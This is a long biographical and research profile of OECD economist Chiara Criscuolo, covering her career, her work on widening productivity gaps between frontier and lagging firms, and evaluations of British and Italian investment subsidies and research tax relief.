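# Chiara Criscuolo: her career and her research on productivity, industrial policy and AI in firms

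## Education, posts and collaborators

Chiara Criscuolo is an Italian-trained economist who studies why some firms are much more productive than others and what governments can do about it. She heads the Productivity, Innovation and Entrepreneurship (PIE) Division at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris, which gathers comparable statistics from its mostly rich member countries and advises their governments. Economists know her mainly for work on the widening gap between the most productive firms and the rest, and for a study of a British investment subsidy. More recently, she has examined which firms adopt artificial intelligence (AI).

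Productivity is output relative to the inputs used to make it. The simplest measure, labour productivity, is output per worker or per hour worked, and economists usually count output as value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services). A firm can raise its labour productivity just by buying more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP), which OECD papers often call multi-factor productivity, accounts for this by measuring the output that the measured quantities of labour, capital and other inputs do not explain. If two bakeries have the same staff, ovens and flour and one makes a tenth more bread, that bakery's TFP is a tenth higher. Economists cannot observe TFP directly and calculate it as a remainder, so it includes the effects of good management and better technology as well as any errors in measuring the inputs.

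Criscuolo works almost entirely with microdata, or records on individual firms, plants or workers rather than totals for an industry or country. A national total can show a slowdown, but not whether every firm slowed or only the weaker ones.

### Siena and University College London

According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2008), Criscuolo graduated in economics from the University of Siena in 1998 and won a prize as the best economics graduate of her year. She took a master's degree at University College London (UCL) in 1999 and stayed on for a doctorate.

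Criscuolo submitted her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Firms' Heterogeneity in Productivity and Wages* (2004), to UCL. The title page names the university and gives the date as November 2004. Her CV dates the degree to 2005, probably because some months passed between submission and award. RePEc's *Chiara Criscuolo*, an entry in a large database of economics papers, mistakenly lists the doctorate as a 2004 degree from the London School of Economics (LSE).

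John Van Reenen supervised her thesis. Jonathan Haskel, now a professor at Imperial College London, brought her into projects on British firms, and Ralf Martin was her other regular co-author in those years. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical agency, hosted her for three years and gave her access to the business records that most of the thesis is based on.

### The thesis: multinationals and innovation

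Of the five studies in the thesis, one covers the shareholders of listed British companies, one covers wages in Germany, and the other three use ONS microdata. In the first of those three, Criscuolo and Martin re-examined the comparison between foreign-owned and British-owned plants in Britain, which had figured in arguments for subsidising foreign investors. Earlier researchers had found that the foreign-owned plants were more productive. But a foreign owner is a multinational by definition, while most British plants belong to firms that operate only at home, so the apparent benefit of foreign ownership might simply be a benefit of belonging to a multinational.

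To separate the two, Criscuolo and Martin matched a compulsory annual business survey with an ONS register of firms that invest abroad or receive foreign investment. This let them identify British multinationals, which nobody had done before in a large set of British plant data. Their data covered about 19,000 manufacturing plants between 1996 and 2000. They compared plants within the same narrow industry and year, accounted for region, and estimated how much productivity differed with US ownership, other foreign ownership and membership of any multinational. They then did the same for total factor productivity (TFP), also accounting for capital, materials and plant size.

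| Estimated lead | Value added per worker | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| US-owned plants over all British-owned plants | 42% | 8% |
| Other foreign-owned plants over all British-owned plants | 30% | 4% |
| British multinationals' plants over purely domestic firms' plants | 30% | 5% |
| US-owned plants over British multinationals' plants | 15% | 4.5% |
| Other foreign-owned plants over British multinationals' plants | 5% | 1% (not statistically significant) |

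When foreign-owned plants are compared with British multinationals, the advantage in total factor productivity (TFP) almost disappears for non-American owners but remains for American ones. Much of the raw productivity gap came from equipment, as US-owned plants had about £85,500 of capital per worker, against £38,200 at purely domestic plants. Doms and Jensen had reported in 1998 that American multinationals also led inside the United States, where home advantage might have explained their lead, but it cannot explain their lead in Britain.

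Plants that changed hands provided evidence on where the multinationals' lead came from. Part of the advantage seemed to pass to the plants they acquired, as one would expect if firms share know-how among their plants. Another part came from selection, because multinationals took over plants that were already productive. Selection accounted for most of the extra American lead, because US firms bought plants about 10% more productive than those bought by other multinationals. When British firms began investing abroad, their plants at home showed no short-term productivity gain.

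Criscuolo and Martin had no prices for individual plants, which weakens all of these results because a plant that charged higher prices could appear to produce more. The US lead remained when they used a method that allows for imperfect competition, though in the smallest sample it was significant only at the 10% level. By July 2008 the *Review of Economics and Statistics* had accepted the study for publication.

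In the next chapter, Criscuolo, Haskel and Matthew Slaughter examined why multinationals innovate more. They treated new ideas as something firms produce using researchers and knowledge from elsewhere. Using British plants' answers to an innovation survey covering 1998 to 2000, they found that exporters and multinationals produced more innovations than purely domestic firms, and that having more researchers explained only part of the difference. Exporters and multinationals also learned more from suppliers and customers, and multinationals could draw on knowledge from the rest of their company worldwide.

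A further chapter linked the same survey to production records for manufacturing. Its three connected parts cover what firms spend on innovation, the new products and processes that result, and how much faster their productivity then grows. Outside knowledge mattered for innovation, which in turn mattered for TFP growth. Other British researchers had dismissed the innovation survey as too inconsistent to use. A fair amount of the work went into cleaning the survey and matching it to the ONS business data, which was probably as useful to later researchers as the results.

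### Early posts

Criscuolo began teaching before she finished her studies. She lectured in macroeconomics at Siena from 2000 to 2003 and taught a course for regulators at City University in London in autumn 2001. She was also a research fellow at the Centre for Research into Business Activity from September 2001 to February 2007.

Criscuolo's CV lists a post as an OECD economist in 2005 and consulting work for the organisation on offshoring and innovation from 2006 to 2008, before the 2009 joining date that her biographies usually give. In September 2005 she became a research fellow at the LSE's Centre for Economic Performance, which Van Reenen then directed. In 2006 she received a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship worth £242,005. While at the LSE, she, Martin, Van Reenen and Henry Overman began their study of the British investment subsidy. She held the LSE post until she left for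 Paris in 2009 (her biographies don't give the month) and has since been linked to the centre as a research associate.

Criscuolo's CV of July 2008 does not list a post at Cambridge. Later biographies include the university among the academic posts she held before the OECD, but none gives a date. Either she held the post in the year or so between that CV and her move to Paris, or it was too minor to list.

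### Rising through the OECD

The OECD's *2016 Conference of the Global Forum on Productivity* (2016), a booklet of speakers' biographies, lists Criscuolo as a senior economist in the Structural Policy Division of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. The OECD's *2017 Conference of the Global Forum on Productivity* (2017) lists her at the same rank, running a unit on productivity and enterprise dynamics. By December 2022 she was head of the Productivity and Business Dynamics Division. She was promoted between June 2017 and that date, but the sources found do not give a more precise date.

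The division took its present name later still, some time between December 2022 and her departure in March 2024. The OECD's *Chiara Criscuolo*, a speaker's biography for a 2021 event, already has the new name, but event pages draw on profiles that people update, so the printed list of December 2022 is better evidence.

Much of her work in these years was running microdata projects that covered many countries. Confidentiality rules make it hard to pool firms' records from several countries, so the OECD writes one program that partners in each country run on their own data. The partners send back summary figures that identify no firm. The results are comparable because everyone uses the same definitions, but the researchers in Paris cannot check an odd-looking firm's records themselves.

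### The Global Forum on Productivity

Criscuolo was also responsible for the Global Forum on Productivity (GFP), an OECD programme through which governments pay for research on productivity and meet to discuss it. Teams in the Economics Department and her directorate started it in 2015. According to the OECD's *The Global Forum on Productivity at 10*, its founders wanted to know why new technology was spreading so slowly from leading firms to others. They also planned work on cities and regional clusters, international supply chains, and the public institutions that promote productivity.

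A Steering Group of paying members governs the Forum. The OECD's *Activities report 2022* (2022) lists 21 members: 19 countries, the European Commission and the Asian Productivity Organization. Each commits at least 25,000 euros a year, for a total of at least 525,000 euros. The members meet in autumn to hear the year's research results and agree the next year's programme. In spring they review the accounts and appoint co-chairs from among themselves. The co-chairs in 2022 were officials from Portugal, Italy and Germany.

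Criscuolo co-manages the Forum as part of the OECD staff, who carry out what the members have chosen. Co-chairing it is a separate job. No published job description gives the details of her role, but the staff's work includes running the research projects, organising the conferences and publishing a series of working papers. She shared the management with the Economics Department. The December 2022 team list includes her alongside two of that department's division heads, Mame Fatou Diagne and Filiz Unsal.

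Under this arrangement, the governments that receive the advice also choose the research questions. There is no sign in these documents that they determine the findings, but the agenda has changed with their interests. Telework became a subject after COVID-19, and workforce skills grew into a major theme. The effect of cities and clusters was one of the four original priorities but has no heading of its own in the OECD's ten-year review. In the same review, the OECD credits the Forum with directly influencing policy in several countries, though this is its assessment of its own programme.

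### The people she worked with

Giuseppe Nicoletti, an economist in the OECD's Economics Department and a former head of its Structural Policy Analysis Division, wrote the Forum's 2021 studies of workforce skills and of telework with Criscuolo and others. This research is the main evidence of his role in the Forum. He is not on the December 2022 team list, and it is unclear whether he formally co-managed the Forum with Criscuolo before then.

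Peter Gal has worked with Criscuolo on more subjects than almost anyone else. He came to the OECD in 2011 after working at the International Monetary Fund and Hungary's central bank, was the Forum's project manager in 2022, and is now deputy head of a division in the Economics Department. He and Criscuolo have written about employment in young firms, the productivity frontier, skills and telework. Dan Andrews wrote the frontier papers with them. He joined the OECD in 2009 after a decade at the Reserve Bank of Australia, and by 2016 he led the Economics Department's work on productivity.

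Flavio Calvino is a senior economist in Criscuolo's division, where he leads a team on firms, digital transformation and the spread of technology. They first published together on start-ups, then on the slowdown in new firms' entry and growth, and most recently on AI adoption.

### The World Bank Group and the return to Paris

Criscuolo headed the OECD division until March 2024 and in April became a principal economist at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. Both dates come from *Chiara Criscuolo*, a short note she wrote for the University of Siena. She stayed in Paris. Her unit has a different name in each of three biographies, and in the last it is part of the World Bank's research department, so either she moved within the group or the group reorganised.

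She is now head of the PIE Division and co-manager of the Forum again, according to the most recent biography, IFC's *Chiara Criscuolo*. It dates her World Bank Group years from 2024 to 2026 but doesn't give the month she returned. Bruegel's *Chiara Criscuolo*, from a Brussels think tank, and the World Bank's *Chiara Criscuolo* still describe her as an IFC economist.

Research that clearly dates from her time at the World Bank Group is hard to find. The working papers RePEc lists for 2024 to 2026 are in OECD, LSE and other academic series, and none is in a World Bank series. The papers cover tax relief for research, competition between firms, government venture capital, and the risk natural disasters pose to supply chains. Papers often appear a year or two after the work behind them, so many of these probably began at the OECD before she left. RePEc has also lost contact with her, so its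 list may be incomplete.

### Boards and honours

Criscuolo sits on the national productivity boards of France and Portugal, independent panels that advise on productivity and competitiveness. European governments began setting up these boards after the EU's member states recommended them in 2016. Bruegel says she was appointed to the French board in 2017 as one of eleven economists. Her co-authors on its 2019 report include Olivier Blanchard and Agnès Bénassy-Quéré. An earlier IFC profile, also titled *Chiara Criscuolo*, lists the Portuguese seat without a date, along with advisory roles at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa and at an LSE programme on innovation and diffusion.

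She is also a Fellow of the Royal Economic Society, the British professional body for economists. The society chose its first fellows in spring 2025, according to the University of St Andrews Business School's announcement *Professor David A. Jaeger named RES Fellow* (2025), so she received the title then or later. The society had also awarded her a separate junior fellowship in 2002, when she was a doctoral student.

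## Productivity gaps between firms

To tell whether the gap between more and less productive firms is growing, economists need records on many firms, including small ones, in several countries. These records are confidential, so each country runs code on its own data, and Criscuolo's team at the OECD works from the summary results. Eric Bartelsman and others pioneered this method, called distributed microdata analysis, in the early 2000s. The team uses it in two large projects, MultiProd on productivity and DynEmp on start-ups and jobs.

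### MultiProd and DynEmp

For MultiProd, national experts usually supply two sets of data. One is a production survey or a set of tax records, which gives each firm's output, staff, wages and investment but may cover only a sample of firms. The other is the business register, which lists nearly every firm but records little beyond its industry, age and number of staff. The MultiProd code uses the register to weight the firms in the survey. If a country surveys every large firm but only one small firm in ten, each small firm in the survey counts ten times. The code then calculates figures for each industry and year, such as the productivity of the firm at the 10th percentile.

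Much of the difficulty comes from small differences in how countries define things. The owner of a one-person firm may count as an employee in one country and not in another. The main results from the latest version of the code therefore leave out firms with fewer than two people, according to the OECD's *MultiProd (v2.1)* (2025), a guide for participating countries. The method is also slow, because a researcher with a new question may have to wait for every country to run new code. This probably helps explain why an article the team published in 2024 uses data that stop in 2014.

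DynEmp uses only the business register, so it can track firms as they open, grow and close but cannot measure their productivity. Criscuolo, Gal and Carlo Menon reported in 2014 that fewer firms were entering and leaving the market across 18 countries. Calvino and Criscuolo found in 2019 that this decline was steeper in industries that rely heavily on digital technology.

### The best versus the rest

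MultiProd cannot show which firms are the most productive in the world, because firms from different countries never appear in the same file. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal instead used Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts. They published their first results in 2015, and a 2016 version became the standard reference. *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (2026) still cites it for the common view of Europe's productivity problem as a divide between highly productive firms and a long tail of weak ones.

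The latest version, *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019), uses company accounts from 24 OECD countries for 1997 to 2014. It excludes farming, finance and firms that averaged fewer than about 20 employees. It also adjusts for inflation and for price differences between countries, so that a firm does not look productive merely because it operates in an expensive country.

They defined the frontier as the most productive 5% of firms in each industry in each year, regardless of country. That comes to about 80 companies in a typical industry and 400 to 500 in a crowded one such as retail. In 2013, frontier firms were on average three to four times as productive as the others. Frontier firms also paid higher wages and had larger sales, but in services they did not have significantly more staff when firms were ranked by TFP.

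Economists usually express such gaps in logarithms. If one firm produces €200,000 of value added per worker and another produces €100,000, the first produces twice as much per worker. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the gap is 0.69, or 69 log points. To turn a log gap back into a ratio, one raises e (about 2.718) to the power of the gap. For small gaps, one log point is almost the same as 1%.

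Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity at frontier firms grew by 2.8 log points a year in manufacturing, compared with 0.6 at all other firms. In services the figures were 3.6 and 0.4. If the two invented firms grew at the manufacturing rates for those twelve years, the first would reach about €280,000 per worker and the second about €107,000. The log gap between them would widen from 0.69 to 0.96, and the first would produce 2.6 times as much per worker as the second.

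These rates describe groups whose members change every year, so any single firm may not have grown that fast. A group of each year's most productive firms can also increase its lead simply because firms' productivity becomes more erratic. Andrews and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with three-year averages of each firm's productivity, and the gap still widened.

The figures for firms below the frontier are more doubtful. Orbis covers small firms poorly, and its US data cover mostly listed companies. In 2020 Criscuolo's team checked the database against MultiProd, DynEmp and industry statistics. They concluded in *Coverage and representativeness of Orbis data* that it is suitable for studying top performers, multinationals and average performance, but less suitable for studying weak firms, entry and exit, or the whole range of firms.

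Andrews and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. Their regressions account for differences between countries and years, and they compared their results with national accounts, which include the smallest businesses. Productivity in the national accounts grew more slowly than at the frontier but faster than among the other firms in Orbis, and its ups and downs were closer to those of the other firms than to those of the frontier. The comparison supports the broad trend but cannot show what happened among firms with fewer than 20 employees, which are the great majority of firms.

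### Capital, prices and market power

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the leading firms' growing lead in output per worker came only from buying more machines. They estimated TFP for each firm, redefined the frontier as the top 5% by TFP, and found that the gap widened to a similar degree. Their capital figures came from balance sheets, which include some software and research but leave out brands, staff training and ways of organising work. If the leading firms invested more in these, the benefits would show up in the TFP gap. The authors acknowledge this, and they include management and know-how in what they call technology.

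Orbis, like the data in Criscuolo's thesis, has no prices for individual firms, so market power could explain some of the frontier firms' growing lead in measured productivity. To check this, Criscuolo and her co-authors estimated each firm's mark-up, the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit, and removed it from TFP. The gap between frontier firms and the rest still widened by about as much.

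When the researchers kept the original frontier firms, rising mark-ups explained roughly a third of the divergence in services before the financial crisis, but most of that contribution later disappeared. Mark-ups did not explain the divergence in manufacturing. The correction for mark-ups makes market power a less likely explanation, but it can't rule it out because the researchers had to estimate the mark-ups from the same company accounts.

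### Does slow diffusion explain the slowdown?

Productivity growth slowed in many OECD countries even before the financial crisis. Robert Gordon, an American economist, argued that recent inventions were less important than earlier ones, while Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT thought that digital technology was advancing fast. Andrews and colleagues' results suggest a way to reconcile these views, since leading firms may have kept improving while their methods spread more slowly to other firms.

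To test this, the authors compared how far each firm was behind the frontier in one year with how much its TFP had grown by the next. Firms further behind usually grow faster because they have more to copy. The regression coefficient measures the strength of this effect. A coefficient of 0.1 would mean that a firm makes up about a tenth of its gap in a year, other things being equal. The coefficient fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–2014. Most of the fall came before 2007, so the crisis cannot be the main cause.

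The frontier also became harder to enter. In services, the share of frontier firms that had been at the frontier a year earlier rose from 48% in 2001–2003 to 55% in 2011–2013. Below the frontier, young firms became scarcer and old firms that kept losing money became more likely to survive, though Orbis measures entry and exit poorly.

Besides slow diffusion, another possible cause of the widening gap is that digital products cost almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve a whole market. The labour productivity gap widened about 3 percentage points a year faster in data services, the category that includes Google, than in other services. In information and communication services, the top 2% of firms also pulled away from the other frontier firms. Andrews and colleagues think both causes probably contributed, but say it is difficult to establish by how much.

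A wider gap need not mean slower productivity growth overall, because faster growth at the frontier raises the average. The paper therefore compared industries over five-year periods and found that productivity grew more slowly where the gap widened more. At the average rate of divergence, about 2.3 percentage points a year, the estimate implies 0.6 points less productivity growth a year. That is a large effect, but some of it is arithmetic, because when ordinary firms do badly for any reason, the gap widens and the industry's average falls. The result makes it unlikely that the gap grew only because the leaders sped up, but it doesn't show that slow diffusion held the others back.

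Evidence from single countries is also mixed. Some researchers attribute much of Britain's slowdown after the financial crisis to its most productive firms, which is hard to reconcile with the view that frontier firms kept doing well while most others struggled. Some of the disagreement may come from how the frontier is defined. If it is global, many of a country's leading firms count among "the rest", so they too can fall behind. However, Andrews and colleagues cite Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's finding that new technologies now reach each country sooner than they used to but spread less widely once there, which places the problem within countries. The disagreement matters for policy because helping weak firms copy their country's best firms will achieve less if those best firms have stalled too.

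### Regulation and competition

Andrews and colleagues suggested two reasons why diffusion might have slowed. New technology may require more spending on management and reorganisation, which weaker firms find hard to afford. Or competition may be too weak to push those firms to adopt it. They tested the second idea with an OECD index of rules that restrict competition, covering ten service industries in 14 countries from 1998 to 2013. The index measures the rules as written, not how strictly governments enforce them.

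Most governments loosened the rules during these years, and the TFP gap grew more where they did so slowly. In legal and accounting services, for example, the gap grew by 3.8% a year. The authors estimate that 1.7 percentage points of this might have been avoided if reform had gone as far as it did in telecommunications. Across the industries in this exercise, they attribute an average of about 40% of the divergence to slow deregulation.

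This correlation does not prove that weak reform widened the gap. Struggling firms may lobby against reform, in which case the gap would be causing the regulation. Governments may also reform an industry because it is doing badly, which would hide part of reform's benefit. The authors tried to address both problems by using only the part of reform that could be predicted from how strict the rules were at the start and how much other countries were reforming the same industry. The estimated effect became larger but less precise.

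That is some evidence against the lobbying explanation. But the method works only if these pressures affect the gap solely through reform. The first may well affect it in other ways, since years of strict rules could themselves have left an industry's firms weak. *The best vs the rest* (2017), an OECD summary for a wider audience, says more firmly than this evidence allows that weak policy had compounded the problem and needed fixing.

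### Gaps within countries, and wages

*The Great Divergence(s)* (Berlingieri, Blanchenay and Criscuolo, 2019) avoids the main weakness of Orbis by using MultiProd data from 13 countries. These data cover firms of nearly every size, except in Japan, where the survey starts at 50 employees. The paper ranks the firms in each country's industries by productivity and compares the firm at the 90th percentile, which is more productive than 90% of the others, with the firm at the 10th.

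In 2001 the stronger firm produced almost five times as much value added per worker as the weaker one in manufacturing, and more than seven times as much in services. By 2012 this ratio had risen by 14.5% on average, and the ratio for TFP by 12.5%. The gap therefore widened among small firms too, but in a different pattern from the Orbis data. The gap between the middle and the bottom grew throughout the period, while the gap between the top and the middle began to grow only around 2005.

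The two studies are compatible. A comparison that stops at the 90th percentile leaves out most of what happens among the top 5% of firms, and Orbis leaves out many of the weakest. A growing gap at the bottom could mean that middling firms improved while the weakest failed to learn from them, or that firms that would once have closed stayed open. Only the first is a failure of diffusion, and these data cannot separate the two.

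Berlingieri and colleagues also linked the productivity gap between firms to the pay gap between them. The ratio of average pay at high-paying firms to average pay at low-paying firms rose by 12.7% between 2001 and 2012. Pay hardly changed at the 10th percentile but grew by 9.9% at the median firm and 12.6% at the 90th percentile. A 10% rise in the labour productivity ratio typically came with a 4.2% rise in the pay ratio. The productivity ratio rose by 14.5%, which implies a 6.1% rise in the pay ratio, about half of the actual increase.

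With TFP instead of labour productivity, the same calculation explains only 14%, so the "half" depends heavily on the measure. MultiProd records a firm's average labour cost, not individual wages, so the researchers could not see whether high-paying firms paid more just because they employed more skilled people. The link remained when they accounted for the share of skilled workers in each industry, but that does not rule out this explanation for individual firms.

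In the published article, *The great divergence(s)*, Berlingieri, Blanchenay and Criscuolo (2024) narrowed the sample to 12 countries and again found that most of the widening came from the bottom of the distribution. The link between productivity and pay was also stronger at the bottom than at the top. That would make sense if the most productive firms keep part of their advantage as profit, by charging customers more or paying workers less than they contribute.

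### How fast laggards catch up

*Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) directly examines the least productive firms. Criscuolo is one of the article's four authors, and it appeared in print in 2025. It defines laggards as the least productive 40% of firms in a country's industry, a much narrower group than the 95% in *The Best versus the Rest*, and the frontier as the most productive group in the same country. The data cover 13 countries from 1995 to 2014. MultiProd does not provide records of individual firms, so the authors followed groups such as the bottom tenth.

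Criscuolo and her co-authors found that laggards, the least productive firms, were on average younger than other firms and that their productivity grew faster. Many of them were therefore probably new firms still becoming established, rather than the "zombies" that many economists think survive only because competition is weak. But laggards caught up more slowly in industries that use a lot of digital technology or skilled labour, and catch-up slowed over time. Because MultiProd represents small firms properly, these results are better evidence of slower diffusion to the least productive firms than anything from Orbis.

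Some of the apparent catching up may not be real. A firm usually recovers after one bad year, which looks like learning in the data. New firms also often charge low prices to win customers, which makes them look unproductive until they raise their prices. Berlingieri and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Both problems matter less when comparing industries, unless new firms in digital industries keep their prices low for longer.

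Lagging firms in these industries caught up most slowly in countries where workers' education matched their jobs badly and where small firms paid much higher interest than large ones. They caught up faster where governments gave firms more direct funding for research. An earlier version for policymakers, *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants*, concludes that better skills, easier finance and research support can speed up diffusion. That may be right, but these are correlations across a small number of countries that differ in many other ways.

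### Concentration and intangible assets

In many industries the largest firms have also taken a growing share of sales, which economists call rising concentration. Criscuolo, Matěj Bajgar, Jonathan Timmis and others studied this trend in papers from 2019 and 2021, which journals published in 2025 and 2026. They linked it to intangible assets such as software and research. Once a retailer has paid to develop a stock-control program, it can use it in another shop for almost nothing, so the program is worth more to a chain of a thousand shops than to a single store. The rise is clearer in the United States than in Europe, where some measures show a fall. Higher concentration does not prove that competition has weakened, because a firm can gain customers by being better than its rivals.

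Intangible assets offer another explanation for the slowdown. Maarten De Ridder argued in 2024 that differences in how firms adopt them can account for slower productivity growth, fewer new firms and greater market power. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates used a model to compare several possible causes of these trends and found that weaker diffusion explained the most. The two accounts overlap, since software that only large firms can use profitably will also spread slowly. If De Ridder is right, however, removing barriers to competition would help smaller firms less than Andrews and colleagues' estimates suggest, because those firms would still be too small to profit from the investment.

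## Industrial policy and what subsidies achieve

Industrial policy is government action, such as subsidies or tax relief, meant to change what firms produce, where they produce it or how much they invest. It is hard to evaluate because governments usually direct subsidies to places and firms in trouble. A town whose factories are closing may keep losing jobs after it receives grants, and so look worse than a prosperous town that received none, even if the grants saved jobs. To measure the effect of the grants, economists need to know how many jobs the town would have had without them, which nobody can observe.

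Most earlier evaluations of the subsidy Criscuolo studied relied on managers' own estimates of what they would have done without a grant. Such estimates are unreliable because managers who have received public money have a reason to exaggerate the good it did.

### A British subsidy and a change in European rules

In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem when studying Regional Selective Assistance, Britain's main business support scheme from the early 1980s. Firms in poorer areas applied for help with building or modernising a plant, and the government paid up to 35% of the cost. More than 90% of the money went to manufacturers. Applicants had to show that the project would create or protect jobs and would not go ahead without the grant, which officials could not easily check.

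The British government set the scheme's budget, but European Union (EU) rules determined which areas qualified and what share of an investment a grant could cover there. The European Commission revised these rules about every seven years, using indicators such as unemployment and GDP per head. An area's maximum subsidy could change because the area itself had become richer or poorer, but also because the Commission had given one indicator more weight or the EU average had moved.

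Two towns can qualify for the same subsidy, one because of high unemployment and the other because of low income per head. If new rules give more weight to unemployment, the first town's maximum subsidy rises and the second's falls, even though neither town has changed. The researchers used only changes of this kind. The Commission published its indicators but not their weights, so the researchers estimated the weights statistically. They then held each area's characteristics fixed at their values before the 2000 revision and calculated how much the new rules alone would have changed its subsidy. Economists call this predicted change an instrumental variable. Using records on British plants and grants from 1997 to 2004, the researchers tested whether jobs grew faster where the rules had become more generous.

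The method fails if the areas that gained from the new rules were about to recover anyway. That is possible, since unemployment was falling across Britain around 2000 and the worst-hit areas may have had the most room to improve. What Works Growth, a British centre that grades policy evaluations, gives the study four out of five in its guide *How to evaluate area based initiatives*. That is the highest mark the guide allows for this method. Overman, who co-wrote the study, has directed the centre, so the grade is not independent.

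### Jobs, firm size and cost

A rise of ten percentage points in the maximum subsidy increased manufacturing employment by about 10%. In an area with 1,000 manufacturing jobs, raising the maximum from 10% to 20% of an investment's cost would therefore add about 100 jobs. This is the effect of making larger grants available to the whole area, where many firms will receive nothing. The estimate rose from about 7% in a January 2016 revision of the paper to 9% in the accepted version and 10% in the published one.

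The number of unemployed people fell by about 3% for the same rise in subsidy, according to the 2016 revision, or about 30 people in an area with 1,000 unemployed. Criscuolo and her co-authors found no sign that the new jobs had come at the expense of unsubsidised firms in the same area or of neighbouring areas that did not qualify. Applicants had to sell mainly to national or international markets, which protected local rivals. But competitors farther away could still have lost business, and a comparison of neighbouring areas would not detect that.

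All of the employment growth came from small firms, defined in the later versions as those with fewer than 50 workers. Large firms took the money but did not expand. They may have used grants for investments they were going to make anyway, or added jobs at a subsidised plant while cutting them at another. They may also not have needed the money, because banks were already willing to lend to them. Officials could reduce both practices by checking more carefully, but this would not make a grant useful to a firm that can already borrow all it needs.

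The subsidy raised investment but had no effect on total factor productivity (TFP). It may have lowered the overall productivity of British manufacturing, because less productive plants were more likely to receive grants, which increased their share of employment. A government that wants jobs in poor areas may accept this, but it cannot expect the same subsidy to narrow the productivity gap between firms.

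Estimates of the cost per job vary widely. The 2012 draft, *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, puts it at $6,300. The American Economic Association's *Lessons from the UK's industrial policy* (2019), a summary of the published article, reports that the scheme saved just under 156,000 jobs a year for $553 million a year, or $3,541 per job. It adds that more cautious assumptions raise this to as much as $24,662. Both of the later figures seem to be a year's spending divided by the number of jobs it supported. If so, they are closer to the cost of keeping one job for one year than to the cost of creating a permanent one.

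### Law 488 and the question of firm size

If only small firms respond to subsidies, governments should stop giving them to large ones. Italy's Law 488 programme is a good test of this conclusion. It financed 77,000 investment projects between 1996 and 2007 at a cost of nearly €26 billion in 2010 prices, and about 85% of the money went to the poorer South. Officials scored the applications in each region and funded them from the top of the list until the money ran out. Firms just above the cut-off had almost the same scores as firms just below it, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the subsidy.

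Cingano, Palomba and colleagues used this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, in *Making Subsidies Work* (2025). Firms just above the cut-off invested 43% more over three years than those just below it, and after six years their employment was 17% higher. Revenue and value added rose by about as much as employment, so productivity hardly changed, as in Britain. The researchers did not find that the subsidised firms had grown at the expense of other local firms.

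Their results by firm size differ from the British ones. In *Public Subsidies, Political Discretion, and Policy Effectiveness* (2021), an earlier draft of their article, Cingano and his co-authors reported that employment at the smaller firms grew by more than 30%, but that larger firms created more jobs, and more cheaply. A job cost €50,000 at the largest tenth of firms and roughly ten times as much at the smallest. One reason is that even fast growth at a small firm adds few jobs. A firm with 10 workers that grows by 30% adds three, as many as a firm with 200 workers adds by growing 1.5%. Small firms also received more money per worker. The published article confirms that very small firms usually cost more per job, though it relies on a broader set of estimates.

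In both studies, small firms grew faster in percentage terms. The results differ for large firms, as grants to them created no jobs in the British study. The design of the schemes may explain the difference. Law 488 applicants competed for limited funds and scored higher if they promised more jobs or put in more of their own money, which may have made it harder to get a grant for doing nothing new. "Large" may also mean something different in the two studies, because the Italian applicants included many very small firms. *Investment Subsidies Effectiveness*, a study of another regional programme, found that only medium-large firms increased their innovative investment. The British result is therefore weak grounds for a general rule against subsidising large firms.

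Italian jobs were also much more expensive. Across all firms, Law 488 cost €178,000 per new job, or about €54,000 for each year a job lasted during the six years studied. Cingano and colleagues convert the second figure to $71,000, nearly three times the most cautious British estimate. A new job cost €68,000 in the North and Centre but €241,000 in the South, where the money was mainly meant to help. These averages include firms far from the cut-off, for which the researchers had to compare funded firms with unfunded ones of similar age, recent growth and workforce skills. Other evaluations of the law reached different conclusions. One put the cost at €60,000 to €100,000 per job, and another found that firms had only brought forward investments they were already planning.

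### Measuring what governments spend

Regional Selective Assistance amounted to only about 0.1% of all investment in Britain. At the OECD, Criscuolo turned to measuring how much governments spend on industrial policy in total. This is difficult because the support is spread over many ministries and much of it consists of tax breaks. The project, called Quantifying Industrial Strategies (QuIS), adds up these measures so that countries can be compared. Criscuolo, Guy Lalanne and Luis Díaz published the method in 2022, and a larger team published results for nine countries in 2023.

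Grants and tax relief in those nine countries rose from about 1.5% of GDP in 2019 to 3% in 2021, according to the QuIS figures that Cingano and his co-authors cite. In 2021 governments were supporting businesses that had closed during the pandemic, so the doubling does not prove that they had permanently adopted a more active industrial policy. But even the 2019 figure is large enough to make the British results an uncertain guide. A small scheme can expand employment in a few areas without affecting wages or prices elsewhere, while a programme worth several percent of GDP may draw workers and materials away from unsubsidised firms across the economy.

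Criscuolo and Lalanne also developed a framework for designing such policies, first in a 2022 OECD paper with Nicolas Gonne and Kohei Kitazawa and then in a 2024 article, *A New Approach for Better Industrial Strategies*. They separate measures that help firms produce, such as investment grants, from measures that create demand for their products, such as government purchasing. They define an industrial strategy as a group of these measures chosen to serve one aim. On this view, a study of a single subsidy may not show how its effect depends on other measures. A grant for new machinery, for example, may achieve little where nobody can operate the machines but much more alongside a training programme.

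### Why studies of research tax relief disagree

Tax relief for research and development (R&D) made up about 55% of government support for business R&D in OECD countries in 2021. Economists disagreed about how well it worked. They measure its effect with an elasticity, the percentage change in research spending when the after-tax price of research rises by 1%. Studies of whole countries or industries found elasticities of about −0.5, so a 10% cut in the price raises spending by about 5%. Several recent studies of individual firms found values between −1.5 and −4.

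The difference matters a great deal for public budgets. If *e* is the elasticity and *s* is the share of research spending that a firm gets back through lower taxes, each extra dollar of relief brings about this much extra research:

−*e* / (1 − *s*(1 + *e*))

For a firm that gets back 20 cents in the dollar, an elasticity of −0.5 gives about 56 cents of research for each dollar of relief (0.5 / 0.9), and an elasticity of −4 gives $2.50 (4 / 1.6).

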